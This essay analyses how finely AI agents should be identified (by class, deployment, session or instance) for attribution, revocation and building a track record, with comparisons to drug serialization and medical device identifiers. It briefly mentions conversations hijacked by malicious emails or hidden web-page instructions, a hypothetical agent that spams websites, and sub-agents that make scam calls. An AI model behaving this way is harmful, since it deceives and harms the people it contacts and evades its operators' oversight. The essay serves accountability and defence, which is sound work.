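# How finely to identify AI agents: by class, deployment, session or instance

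## What an agent identifier can name

An agent identifier is a string that refers to an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose actions and then carries them out on other systems, for instance by querying a database or sending an email. Companies that run agents usually run more than one copy. One support agent may hold thousands of conversations at once for many businesses, and when a conversation leads to a change in someone's records, the log of that change includes an identifier for the requester. That identifier may refer to the whole product, one business's installation of it, one conversation, or one running copy.

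Suppose a log contains the line "support-agent deleted record 4411", and nobody meant to delete that record. An investigator needs to find the conversation that led to the deletion, see what the agent had read before it acted, and stop any other copy that is about to do the same. If every copy uses the name support-agent, the line identifies only the product and the time of day. The investigator has to get the rest from elsewhere, such as the operator's internal records, if the operator kept any.

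### Identifiers and credentials

An identifier proves nothing by itself, since anybody can type "support-agent" into a request. Proof comes from a credential, which is a key or a signed and usually expiring document that entitles its holder to use the identifier. A credential can be replaced without changing the identifier, just as an employee who loses a badge gets a new one and keeps the same staff number. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's proposal for an internet standard, would require that an agent's identifier not be derived from its cryptographic key, so that the agent can change keys and keep its identifier.

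An identifier can be more specific than the proof behind it. An operator could give each conversation its own number and include that number in every request, while using one key for all conversations. The log would then identify each conversation separately, but the receiving service (the system that the agent calls, which decides whether to accept the request and what to log) would have to trust the operator that the numbers were correct. An agent that obtained the shared key in one conversation could also send requests under another conversation's number.

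Agents commonly call outside services through OAuth, a standard that gives an application limited access to somebody's account without revealing the password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2025) uses the example of a financial management service that needs to see a customer's bank transactions. The customer logs in at the bank's authorization server, the system that issues credentials, and approves the request. The financial service receives a grant, which it exchanges for an access token, a short-lived credential with limited permission, such as reading transactions but not moving money. The service sends the token with each request for data, and the bank's resource server (OAuth's term for the receiving service) checks the token before it answers.

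In OAuth, the financial service is the client, and every client needs a client ID. Typically the developer registers the application with the authorization server, which assigns it this ID, a string unique among that server's clients. Hardt and colleagues state that the client ID is not a secret and that servers must not rely on it alone to authenticate a client. The client ID is therefore an identifier, unlike the access token, which is a credential.

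One OAuth registration covers every running copy of an application. *The Identity Problem Hiding in AI Agent Deployments*, a blog post by the security company CrowdStrike, explains that the client ID in an agent's access token therefore identifies the type of agent, and that OAuth has no standard field for the particular copy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a login standard built on OAuth, also finds that an agent's identity today is often just a client ID, and calls that uninformative.

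Inside an organisation's own infrastructure, a widely used alternative is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which provides a format for naming workloads and a system for certifying them. SPIFFE defines a workload as one piece of software running with a particular configuration for a single purpose. Under this definition, a workload may consist of many running copies that all perform the same task.

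A SPIFFE name looks like a web address. It begins with a trust domain, the set of systems whose identifiers one authority issues under its own rules, such as a whole company or only its test environment. A path follows, and SPIFFE's specification lets the administrator decide what the path means. An operator could write `spiffe://acme-agents/support/customer-17` for one customer's support agent, or add a segment for each conversation. The matching credential, called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document), contains one such name and a signature from the trust domain's authority. Other software in the domain checks the signature against the authority's public keys.

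South cautions that SPIFFE depends on control of the infrastructure. The authority can certify a workload because it can inspect the machine the workload runs on, but a receiving service at another company cannot inspect that machine.

### Class, deployment, session and instance

An agent class is a product and version, such as Support Agent 3.2, and is the same for every copy, whoever runs it. A deployment is one installation of a class, configured for one operator or customer. For example, an airline might connect Support Agent 3.2 to its booking records and give it the airline's instructions and permissions. A session is one bounded conversation or task, such as a single traveller's refund request. An agent instance is one agent with its own context and history, whichever server process runs it. Context is the text the model is working from, including the conversation so far and the results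 of earlier actions.

Session and instance often coincide, but one instance can span many sessions. An agent in a team's chat channel, for example, may keep its history for weeks and take on dozens of tasks. One session can also contain more than one instance, as when an agent handling a refund starts a helper agent, with a fresh context, to search the policy documents. If the helper made the deletion, a session identifier would let the investigator find the right conversation but wouldn't show which of the two agents sent the command.

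*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) instead distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent, the workload (a running process or container) and delegated identity, meaning authority that a person or organisation has passed on. The model is coarser than the agent class because many products can use the same model. Delegated identity isn't really a level, and Otsuka and colleagues concede that it is not a peer of the others, since any agent can carry it. It identifies the person or organisation an agent acted for. A log needs that too, but a person's name can't distinguish two copies of support-agent acting for that person at the same time.

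### Why a replica is not an instance

Operators commonly run a service as several identical server processes, called replicas, that share the work. Kubernetes is a widely used system that runs software across many machines. Its documentation page *ReplicaSet* explains that the operator sets the number of replicas, and Kubernetes creates and deletes them to maintain that number. Because replicas are interchangeable, it doesn't matter which one takes a request. Red Hat, which sells a Kubernetes platform, uses "replica", "instance" and "clone" as synonyms, which does no harm for an ordinary website.

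An agent, though, has a history that need not be stored in the process. Suppose a platform keeps the text of each conversation in a database. A customer writes at 14:02, and replica 7 loads the conversation, runs the model, calls a tool, saves the result and turns to other customers. When the customer replies at 14:06, replica 31 is free, so it loads the same conversation and continues. At 14:09 Kubernetes deletes replica 7. The customer is still dealing with the same agent in every respect that bears on record 4411, because the instructions, the history and the half-finished task are the same. The other conversations that replica 7 was handling at 14:02 had only the machine in common. CrowdStrike argues that, since an agent has to keep its context across several interactions, "instance" is better understood as a logical concept, an ongoing task or session, than as a process.

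Sharing a process also weakens security. SPIFFE assumes that workloads are isolated well enough to keep a malicious one from stealing another's credentials. Two conversations inside one process may lack that isolation, so giving each its own key protects them less than it appears to unless the operator also isolates them from each other.

Some platforms may avoid the problem by starting a new container for each task and destroying it afterwards. The process and the instance then begin and end together, so the name of the process can also serve as the name of the instance. Otsuka and colleagues seem to have this kind of arrangement in mind when they write that one agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous workload instances, which the infrastructure distinguishes.

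Writers on agent identity use "instance" to mean different things. An older draft on client registration from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, uses "client instance" for a deployed copy of a piece of software, such as an app on one phone. McGuinness defines an agent instance as "a specific agent session, task execution, or runtime", which covers a conversation and possibly a process. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an early, exploratory draft that does not represent the position of Carleton's employer, Anthropic, describes platforms that create an agent for each channel, repository or pipeline and may keep it for weeks or months. Carleton's example is a "Support Triage Agent" tied to a single chat channel. By the definitions above, it is an instance because it has its own context. But each of Carleton's agents also has its own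 configuration, and one that lasts for months is close to being a deployment.

### An illustrative fleet

This example uses invented numbers to distinguish the levels. One agent class, support-agent, runs in 100 customer deployments, which together handle 200,000 sessions a day. Each session lasts 15 minutes and is a separate instance with no helpers. Fifty replicas share the work. In each session, the agent makes 40 tool calls, which are requests to other systems.

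A day's 200,000 sessions of 15 minutes each total 3,000,000 session-minutes. Dividing by the 1,440 minutes in a day gives an average of about 2,080 sessions running at once. The average assumes that work arrives evenly around the clock and across customers. A real support desk has busy afternoons and a few very large customers, so its peaks would be higher. Tool calls come to 8 million a day, or about 93 a second.

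The candidate set is the set of running instances that could have taken an action, given the identifier in the log. For the deletion of record 4411, the size of the set depends on what "support-agent" identifies.

| Identifier in the log | Names in use | Average candidate set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent class | 1 | about 2,080 |
| Replica | 50 | about 42 |
| Deployment | 100 | about 21 |
| Session or instance | 200,000 new ones a day | 1 |

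A replica's name is less useful here than a deployment's. If the platform spreads work at random, the 42 conversations on one replica would belong to about 34 different customers, and the investigator would have to go through all of them. Logging deployment and replica together works better. On average, only 0.4 other conversations of the same customer sit on the same replica, so the pair singles out one conversation about two times in three. This depends on chance, and it usually fails for a customer ten times the average size.

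The investigator might narrow the search to the 21 candidates without any identifier, by reasoning that record 4411 belongs to one customer and only that customer's deployment should be able to access it. That reasoning fails if the fault was that another customer's deployment accessed the record.

Two engineers can agree that every instance in this fleet needs an identifier, yet one may expect 50 identifiers and the other 200,000 a day because they define "instance" differently.

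### Four jobs for an identifier

People use an agent's identifier to grant permission, attribute actions, revoke access and keep a track record. These uses can call for different levels of identification, which is one reason some designs use a nested identifier that records both a stable deployment identity and the particular instance under it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows the request. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular action. Much of that authority can be set for the whole deployment, as when the airline decides what its support agent may access, because deciding again for each traveller would be tedious. CrowdStrike gives a case where the deployment is too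 coarse. An agent that works through personnel cases may have general access to salary data, but its access in each session should be limited to the salary of the employee whose case it is handling. Carleton adds a practical obstacle to anything finer than the deployment. The person who creates an agent typically lacks the authority to set up credentials at the services it will use, so nobody issues credentials per agent, and all the agents of an installation share one.

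The deletion example requires attribution, which calls for the finest level available. South argues that audit logs should show both the person who authorised an action and the specific agent instance that performed it. At present, South notes, the log entry for an agent's call is often indistinguishable from the entry for something the user did directly, so the possible actors include the user as well as agents.

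The revocation reach is the number of instances that an operator cuts off by withdrawing one identifier or credential. It is the counterpart, for revocation, of the candidate set. McGuinness describes in a blog post a company whose records show that "planner-agent" acted for Alice. The company cannot tell which running copy acted, or whether to revoke that copy or disable the whole client. The right reach depends on the fault. If a malicious email has hijacked one conversation, the operator wants to stop one instance. If a customer's key has leaked, the operator has to stop that customer's deployment, about 21 conversations in the fleet. If the new version of the agent is defective, the operator has to stop all 2,080. An operator with only the class identifier can only revoke the whole class, so stopping the hijacked conversation interrupts 100 customers.

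Withdrawing a credential may also not be enough. South argues that when an agent's identity is suspect, its operator has to remove the identity itself from every connected system, since any identity left in place could offer a way back in. This is a minor worry for a 15-minute session but a bigger one for an agent that stays in a channel for months.

An agent needs a lasting identifier to build a track record. Otsuka and colleagues define AI identity as a continuous relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what people observe it to do, and comparing the two requires observations to accumulate under one identifier. A single session in the fleet makes 40 calls. If none goes wrong, an observer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 7%. A deployment makes 80,000 calls a day, and a day without errors lowers that bound to about 1 in 27,000. Both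 figures treat the calls as independent, which they are not, because a confused conversation tends to produce several bad calls in a row. The gap between the figures is so wide that correcting for this hardly matters, so in this fleet only a deployment or a class can build a record. Even that record covers an agent whose instructions and tools may change from one week to the next, and Otsuka and colleagues count both among the mutable parts of an agent. One of Carleton's channel agents, by contrast, may work for months as a single instance under one identifier and make enough calls for a record of its own.

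## Arguments for and against naming every instance

The case for giving every running copy its own identifier comes mainly from *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). The paper notes that copies of one system behave differently. Users give them different instructions, an attacker may hijack one, and one may malfunction. Information published about the whole system has to hold for every user, so it can't include much about what one user typed or one copy read, which is usually what an investigator needs after an incident.

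Their analogy is the aircraft tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and lets an inspector look up that plane's maintenance history as well as facts about all 747s. An "ID" in their sense contains an identifier for the instance plus whatever attributes someone attaches to it, such as a description of the system or a link to past incidents. Only the identifier has to be specific to the instance, and many of the attributes can be the same for millions of instances.

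Chan and colleagues find the existing alternatives too coarse. An API token, the key software uses to access a service, usually identifies a user or a device, and only at that service. A user account distinguishes one user's agents from another's, but not two agents belonging to the same person.

In one hypothetical scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent gathers recommendations for its user from many websites and then starts spamming them. Each website can revoke its own token for the agent, but the agent can then move on to the next website. If the agent presents the same ID everywhere, its operator can connect the complaints and shut it down. In another hypothetical scenario, a user's agent creates sub-agents, perhaps on several companies' platforms, and each sub-agent makes scam phone calls. The phone company stores each caller's ID with the call record, and the police follow links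 between the IDs back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also find the agent by asking internet providers to trace IP addresses, so IDs might only save time in this case.

### What counts as one instance

In the main text of the 2024 paper, an instance is "an abstraction that corresponds to a context window and an (initial) user". For most purposes this is a chat session. An appendix defines an instance more generally as an initial user, which may be a person, a group or other software, and a history of interaction that begins when someone loads the system for that user.

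The definition is based on cause and effect. An instance's next action depends on what it has read and done, but not on what other instances have done unless they exchange messages or change something they share, such as a bank account. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that instances may not be fully independent, because a programming error or a shortcut in the arithmetic could let one computation disturb another on the same processor.

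People can copy and combine software, so the definition needs rules for awkward cases. Chan and colleagues propose these:

- When a user opens a new chat, the operator issues a new identifier.
- When a user reloads a saved conversation, the instance keeps its old identifier, because its earlier incidents and context still bear on its behaviour. They offer this rule tentatively, and would also accept a new identifier that links to the old one.
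- When a user asks for a different answer and then continues from both answers, the two branches get separate identifiers, each with a link to their common ancestor.
- When software merges two users' instances into a composite, for instance to stage a debate between them, the composite gets a new identifier with links to both. The originals may go on running alongside it.
- When a user fine-tunes the system, meaning that they train it further on their own data, the part of the identifier that refers to the system has to change too.

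The reload rule agrees with the earlier support-desk example, in which the agent stayed the same when its conversation moved to another replica. The links also make the exact boundaries less important. One person could define a branch to include its ancestor's history and another could define it to start from nothing, but both can reach the same information if the record links the branch to its ancestor.

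The rules only work for instances that an operator can see. A user can paste an old conversation into a new chat, and the operator will issue a new identifier with no ancestor. A user can also run a private program that sends questions to two instances and blends their answers, which creates a composite that neither operator knows about. An operator could look for such cases by comparing the inputs to a user's instances, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps appropriate only when the stakes are high. Agents that people run on their own machines have no operator to issue identifiers, and Chan and colleagues leave them mostly to future work.

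Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments. They think IDs seem most warranted where an agent makes large financial transactions or contacts people, whether by phone, by message or through a site that hires people for small jobs. Even there, they would let agents without an ID use the service, but at a lower rate. These criteria fit a support agent that pays refunds much better than one that only searches a company's policy documents.

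### What later work changed

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, widened the definition to include the tools and memory available to an instance. They compare instances to processes in an operating system. A process number lets an administrator watch or restrict one running program without affecting the others, and an instance identifier would allow the same for an agent. They also split the functions of the earlier "ID" into three. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company with legal standing, certification supplies claims about the agent that others can check, and the agent ID identifies the instance and can present the other two. They acknowledge that agent IDs help only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools for reviewing or undoing an agent's actions are useful even to the first organisation that installs them.

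*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) similarly gives copies and helpers their own identifiers and a link to the parent that others can verify. Every run of a short-lived agent also gets its own identifier, even if the run lasts seconds. But a long-lived agent keeps one identifier across sessions and restarts for as long as its core attributes and memory persist. This suits an agent that stays in a chat channel for months better than defining an instance by its context window, but it requires someone to judge which attributes are core.

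*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for unique, verifiable identifiers that attribute actions to "the relevant agent or deployment", which would allow an operator to identify only the deployment and not each instance. The arithmetic below gives a rough idea of what the operator would lose by doing so.

### Candidate sets when the time is uncertain

The previous section's candidate sets for the fleet assume that the investigator knows exactly when the action happened. Often the time is less certain, because two systems' clocks disagree or because the only evidence is that a record was in one backup and missing from the next.

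The fleet starts about 139 sessions a minute, and each lasts 15 minutes. A session is a candidate if it was running at any point in the period under suspicion, so the number of candidates is the rate of new sessions multiplied by the session length plus the length of that period. For a five-minute period, if agents are identified only by class, this gives 139 × (15 + 5), or about 2,780 candidates.

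| Identifier in the log | Exact time | 5-minute period | 1-hour period | 1-day period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent class | 2,080 | 2,780 | 10,400 | 202,000 |
| Deployment | 21 | 28 | 104 | 2,020 |
| Instance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table omits the replica because its set doesn't grow in proportion. Conversations move between replicas from message to message, so over an hour a single replica may have served a large share of the fleet, and its name is useful only for a precise moment.

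The figure of 21 for a deployment is also too low, because it assumes that all customers are the same size. If one customer accounts for a fifth of all sessions and the other 99 share the rest equally, the big customer has about 417 instances running and each of the others about 17. Deployment names therefore work worst for the customers with the most traffic. A fifth of all actions come from the big customer, so the average candidate set for an action is 0.2 × 417 + 0.8 × 17, or about 97.

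### Revocation reach

When a malicious email has hijacked a conversation, as in the earlier example, what the operator must interrupt to stop it depends on which identifier the operator can revoke.

| What the operator withdraws | Running instances interrupted | New sessions refused per hour | Effect on the hijacked conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent class | 2,080 | 8,300 | Stops |
| Deployment | 21 | 83 | Stops |
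| Replica | 42 | None | Resumes when another replica loads it |
| Instance | 1 | None | Stops |

The replica is the worst choice. Targeting it interrupts twice as many conversations as targeting the deployment, and it doesn't stop the hijacked one, because any other replica can load the hijacked text from the database.

Instance identifiers have a larger advantage when an attack hits several conversations at once. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions and one session in 200 reads it, affecting about ten of the running instances. If the log of page requests includes instance identifiers, the operator can list those ten and stop them. If it includes only deployment identifiers, the operator can trace the ten only to the deployments of nine or ten customers, and stopping those deployments interrupts about 200 conversations, nearly all of them unaffected by the attack.

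Revoking instances one at a time cannot contain a fault that every copy shares, because new faulty sessions keep starting. If the airline's configuration is bad, its deployment starts another faulty session every 43 seconds. If the defect is in the new version of the agent, the fleet starts more than two a second. The operator therefore also needs a way to revoke coarser identifiers.

### Fine records can be grouped, coarse ones cannot be split

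Every instance belongs to one deployment, and every deployment to one class. An investigator with a log of instance identifiers can therefore count each deployment's actions later, but can't tell instances apart in a log that records only deployment identifiers.

Suppose eight customer records vanish in one afternoon and the log attributes all eight deletions to the airline's deployment. The log would be the same whether one confused conversation deleted all eight records or eight conversations deleted one each. If it was one conversation, the investigator should look for something unusual the agent read in it, whereas eight separate conversations would point to the instructions or permissions they share.

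Grouping instances also lets an operator answer questions that nobody thought of when the log began. An operator may discover in June that a policy document it added in April was wrong, and want to know what happened in every conversation that used it. No one would have created an identifier in advance for the group of instances that loaded that document.

The argument holds only if the operator keeps a record linking each instance to its deployment. If an instance's identifier is just a random number, it can't be grouped with any others once that record is lost. Chan and colleagues' basic design puts the system's identifier before the instance's, which would preserve at least the link to the system. A later section examines such formats.

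An operator could log several coarser facts together instead of instance identifiers, but an investigator would discover only after an incident whether the combination was enough to identify the agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such attributes partial identifiers, which help to tell groups of agents apart but do not guarantee that only one agent fits. The fleet's pairing of deployment and replica is an example, and adding the tool and the exact time would narrow the search further.

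### What an instance identifier leaves out

If the identifier narrows the candidates to one instance, the investigator knows the conversation in which record 4411 was deleted. Finding the cause, which may be a customer's message, a hostile email or a mistake by the model, still requires the conversation's text and the results of its tool calls. The identifier shows which transcript to read, if the operator kept one. That transcript may be enormous if the agent has been running for months. Chan and colleagues foresee identifiers for smaller pieces, such as an instance as it operated between two given times.

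Identifying the instance does not settle who is responsible for what it did. The airline configured the agent, the platform ran it, a traveller gave it a task, and perhaps a stranger wrote the email that hijacked it. All four would find the same instance identifier in the log. *Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats "which agent is acting", on whose behalf and under what authority as distinct questions, and notes that one agent may act for different people under different authorities. The same instance could therefore represent the airline at 14:02 and a traveller at 14:06.

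Chan and colleagues (2025) would do this through identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions, much as a registry links a car's licence plate to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and reveal it only when a harmed party has a good claim. The linked person may not be solely responsible, since a manager who reviews the agent's work, or the company that employs its user, could share the blame.

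An authority and an agent's vendor can find the responsible account even without an agent identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method in which the authority plants distinctive details where the agent will come across them, such as an odd filename on a computer the agent is exploring, or the caller's mood and way of framing the conversation on a phone call. The vendor's logs for each account record these details, and the vendor searches for an account whose logs contain enough of the planted combination. An instance identifier would spare the vendor this search, but the vendor would still need its account records to identify the account.

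An identifier can also mislead. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one and attribute it to a reputable issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent (Chan and colleagues, 2024). Digital signatures and encrypted connections can defend against these attacks, but an issuer may still enter wrong information by mistake. A false match at instance level is arguably worse than a vague one at class level, because it points to a particular user, who may be unable to show that the system failed. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that an ID should not be the sole evidence in an investigation.

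### The objection from reputation

An agent can't build up a track record under a name that lasts 15 minutes, as the fleet's 40-call sessions showed. Economists add the more troubling point that an agent has little reason to behave well if it can freely replace its name.

Friedman and Resnick (2001) give the standard treatment in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, which they wrote with early internet auctions and support forums in mind. In their model, strangers meet in random pairs in each round. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains or loses anything. Everyone can see the history attached to each name, and in every round a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them.

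If names are permanent, players can keep each other honest by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated without cause in the last round. A cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round if still playing. If a share α of players leaves each round, this threat deters cheating as long as 2 × (1 − α) is at least 1, so α can be at most one half. When players can change names for free, the threat fails because a cheat can return as a newcomer, and players cooperate with newcomers.

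Cooperation recovers only if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established players cheat them some of the time and they put up with it. This makes a new name worth less than an old one with a good history. Friedman and Resnick prove that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. The average payoff per round is then 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under permanent names, where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave each round, the payoff is about 0.95. The loss is small because most players in this model are not newcomers at any given time. If only instances had names, each of the fleet's 200,000 daily sessions would be a newcomer, and a bank wary of unknown names would have to be wary of all of them.

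Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study AI agents that sell services and find that a good reputation can tempt an agent to cheat, because it attracts business that the agent could steal from. Let θ be the share of the money passing through its hands that a dishonest agent could take, f the fee that an honest agent earns on the same money, and β the weight that the agent gives to the next period's income relative to this period's. If reputation changes slowly and the agent posts no deposit, a better reputation makes cheating more attractive when θ(1 − β) > f. With the values in their simulations, θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06, this happens when β is below about 0.91. An instance that is about to end has no future income under its own name to weigh against what it could steal.

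I think less of this carries over to the support desk than it seems, because a support agent's session doesn't face a trader's choice of whether to abscond.

The operator is the party that could gain from cheating, and it is still there when the session ends. It is therefore sensible to attach the reputation to the deployment, or to the company behind it, and to use the instance identifier only to trace actions to a particular conversation. An instance's misconduct then damages a reputation that its owner wants to keep.

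That reply assumes that deployments are hard to replace, but some are not. ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on public blockchains, lets anyone register one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of three such blockchains, found that most registered identities were placeholders and that a single feedback record, costing between $0.0027 and $0.055, was enough to fabricate a reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another way to cheat, in which an agent registers many identities and uses them to raise its own reputation score. It proposes tying each identity to a verified person or organisation, so that others can see when many agents have the same owner. A registry that counted each instance as an independent reviewer would make this fraud easier.

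Charging for names is another remedy, but Friedman and Resnick show that a fee large enough to deter rich cheats shuts out poor newcomers. They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per arena, such as an auction site. An intermediary checks the applicant's real identity and signs the new pseudonym in disguised form, so it knows that the person has a pseudonym but not which one. An operator could hold one such name and issue any number of instance identifiers under it.

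### The objection from privacy

If an instance keeps the same ID long enough to earn trust, others can also use that ID to track it. Chan and colleagues (2024) compare this danger to that of cookies, which let websites recognise a returning browser. Services could record which IDs they have dealt with, and an instance that ran for months would reveal a good deal about its user's preferences. Advertisers or political campaigners might then try to influence that agent. Chan and colleagues (2025) add that an attacker who obtained such records could pick out valuable targets and plant malicious instructions on the websites those targets' agents visit most.

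These risks depend on how long an identifier lasts and how many people share it. A traveller's refund session has a very specific identifier, but it expires in 15 minutes and can't be used to link today's request with next month's. The airline's deployment identifier lasts for years but shows only that someone is dealing with the airline. But a personal assistant's deployment serves one person, so a stable deployment identifier can be used to track the user as easily as an instance identifier, and omitting the instance identifier doesn't protect them.

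An operator could show each service a different identifier for the same agent and keep the list that connects them. This blocks casual tracking but helps less against the spamming agent, because only the operator could tell that complaints from different websites were about the same agent. Friedman and Resnick describe the same trade-off in choosing how broad an arena should be. A broader arena makes a bad reputation harder to escape, but it also connects activities that people want to keep apart, such as a support group for alcoholics and an online shop. The operator's list is a risk too, because someone could steal it or a government could demand it.

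### The objection from complexity

Huang and colleagues give the example of an online shop that runs thousands of shopping assistants, each for a few minutes. Issuing, checking and revoking tokens for all of them could overwhelm ordinary identity systems, and they call managing so many short-lived tokens an operational nightmare. Revocation is especially awkward because a service that has stored an agent's permissions may keep accepting requests in an open session after the authorization server revokes the agent's token.

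Much of this burden comes from giving each instance its own credential. The looser arrangement described earlier, with a number for each conversation and one shared key, is far less burdensome and is enough for an investigator who trusts the operator. The operator can cut off a single conversation on its own platform, but an outside service can't rely on the identifier to do the same. Otsuka and colleagues note that where each agent has its own process, the infrastructure can tell the copies apart without enrolling each one.

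Huang and colleagues' framework gives each run a unique identifier, even when the agent is short-lived, so that the run's actions remain attributable. This identifier may be derived from another.

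## How drugs, medical devices and vehicles chose between class and unit identifiers

Other fields have had to decide whether a finer identifier is worth its drawbacks. US law now requires each package of a prescription drug to carry its own number as well as a batch number. The rules for medical devices combine a model number with a lot or serial number, but exempt the least risky devices from the latter. Engineers working on safety radio for cars needed a way to block one faulty car without letting anyone track the others.

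### Medicines: from the batch to the package

A batch, or lot, is a set of packages that a factory makes together and labels with the same lot number. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 also requires a serial number on each package. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Implementing a Pharmaceutical Serialization and Traceability System in the United States* (2014) explains that companies can then authenticate a single package and trace it electronically from the manufacturer to the pharmacy.

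Gaffney (2013) traces the campaign for the law to counterfeits of the cancer drug Avastin that entered the US supply chain in 2012. Some legislators tried to add drug tracing to another bill that year, but failed partly because Congress couldn't agree on whether to track lots or single units.

A counterfeiter can copy a lot number from any genuine package. FDA (2025), a US Food and Drug Administration page of alerts about fake pens of the diabetes drug Ozempic, illustrates what a serial number adds.

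| Alert | Fakes seized | How to recognise them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | Thousands | Lot NAR0074 with serial number 430834149057 |
| April 2025 | Several hundred | Lot PAR0362 with serial numbers beginning 51746517 |
| December 2025 | Dozens | Lot PAR1229 with the "EXP/LOT" text beside the date and lot number instead of above them |

The April 2025 counterfeit Ozempic pens had an authentic lot number but illegitimate serial numbers, according to HealthDay's *FDA and Novo Nordisk Alert Consumers to Counterfeit Ozempic* (2025). A warning based on the lot number alone would also have covered genuine pens. The December 2025 counterfeits also had an authentic lot number, and FDA said they could be identified by the label's layout. Novo Nordisk, the manufacturer, alerted FDA in both cases, so they are weak evidence that pharmacies' own checks catch counterfeits.

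A receiving service could make the same check on an agent by asking the operator whether it ever issued a given instance identifier. This would expose invented identifiers but not stolen ones. A copied drug serial number can be detected when it appears on more than one package, because genuine packages never share one. The 2023 alert lists one serial number although FDA seized thousands of units, which suggests that many fakes shared it. But one agent instance may send 40 requests in a session through several replicas, so a repeated identifier isn't evidence of copying, and the receiving service has to rely on the credential.

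Forecasts of the law's cost varied by source. CBO expected pharmacies to spend more than $150 million in at least one of the first five years, Gaffney reports. It expected little extra cost for manufacturers because California already had similar requirements, but Outsourcing-Pharma's *US Senate Track and Trace Bill Will Not Place a Heavy Burden* (2013) quotes a drug-security consultant who disagreed. Manufacturers estimated about $36 million for a medium-sized company, according to FDAnews' *Manufacturers Estimate Price Tag for Track-and-Trace*.

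Packaging World's *Track-and-trace mandate could be costly* reports that, before the law passed, pharmacy trade groups forecast first-year costs of $84,000 to $110,000 per store. Healthcare Packaging's *Track-and-trace mandate could be costly* puts the groups' upper estimate at about 2% of annual sales and the average net margin at 3%. At that margin, the cost would take about two thirds of a year's profit, though the groups had an interest in a high estimate.

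Much of the expected cost came from using the numbers. *Costs of Proposed Pharmaceutical Track and Trace System Come into Focus* (Gaffney, 2013) lists the main burdens that CBO identified in the House bill: keeping transaction histories for three years, checking products for their identifiers, reporting suspect products to FDA, and paying licence fees. An agent's operator can easily generate an instance identifier, but the receiving service still has to check and store it.

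The smallest recipients have also taken the longest to comply. The package-level requirements took effect on November 27, 2023, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. FDA gave the industry another year to stabilise its systems, and then gave small pharmacies until November 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA grants small dispensers two-year delay for DSCSA tracking rules* (2024). In August 2026 it extended the deadline again, to November 27, 2027, for pharmacies whose owners employ 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians, according to FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) attributes small pharmacies' difficulty to their limited resources and infrastructure.

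Identifying products at a coarser level might not have avoided the delays. FDA's food rule requires tracing only by lot, and Congress has still pushed its enforcement back to July 2028, according to National Law Review's *FDA Proposes Enforcement Discretion for Small Retailers and Restaurants* (2026).

If agents follow the same pattern, large platforms will send instance identifiers years before all small services log them. An investigator who starts from the log of a small service that doesn't yet record them would find only "support-agent deleted record 4411", even if the operator had numbered its instances.

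### Medical devices: a model number with a lot or serial number attached

FDA chose a nested identifier for medical devices. Its *Unique Device Identification System* (2013) requires a two-part code on the label. The first part, the device identifier, identifies the company responsible for the label and the device's version or model. The second, the production identifier, can include a lot number, serial number, expiry date or manufacturing date.

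FDA guidance describes the device identifier, the first part of a medical device's code, as mandatory and fixed, and the production identifier, the second part, as conditional and variable. The production identifier has to include details such as the lot or serial number if they are already on the label. An implant with a serial number on its label therefore gets its own code, while a catheter with only a lot number shares its code with the rest of the lot.

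Companies report each device model to a central FDA database, along with the kinds of production identifier on its label, but they don't submit individual serial numbers. A hospital can look up the model publicly and keeps the record of which patient received which unit in its own files. An agent registry could similarly list classes or deployments and leave instance identifiers in the logs of the operator and the receiving service, which would avoid publishing 200,000 new entries a day for the support fleet.

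FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, with class I the lowest. (These classes are unrelated to agent classes.) The code for a class I device needs no production identifier. FDA reasoned that requiring one would impose significant burdens on devices for which "the public health need for precise identification is less urgent". In four of the roughly seven public comments on this exception, commenters asked for production identifiers on all class I devices or on some, such as electrically powered devices and surgical instruments. FDA agreed that production identifiers were important but left the exception unchanged.

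Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an ordinary retail barcode can serve as the full identifier for a class I device. Class I devices that FDA has excused from its good-manufacturing rules need no code at all. Most commenters on that exemption wanted it to cover all of class I, but FDA refused because class I devices make up most medical devices and are frequently subject to adverse events and recalls. A box of identical single-use devices, other than implants, can carry one code for all of them.

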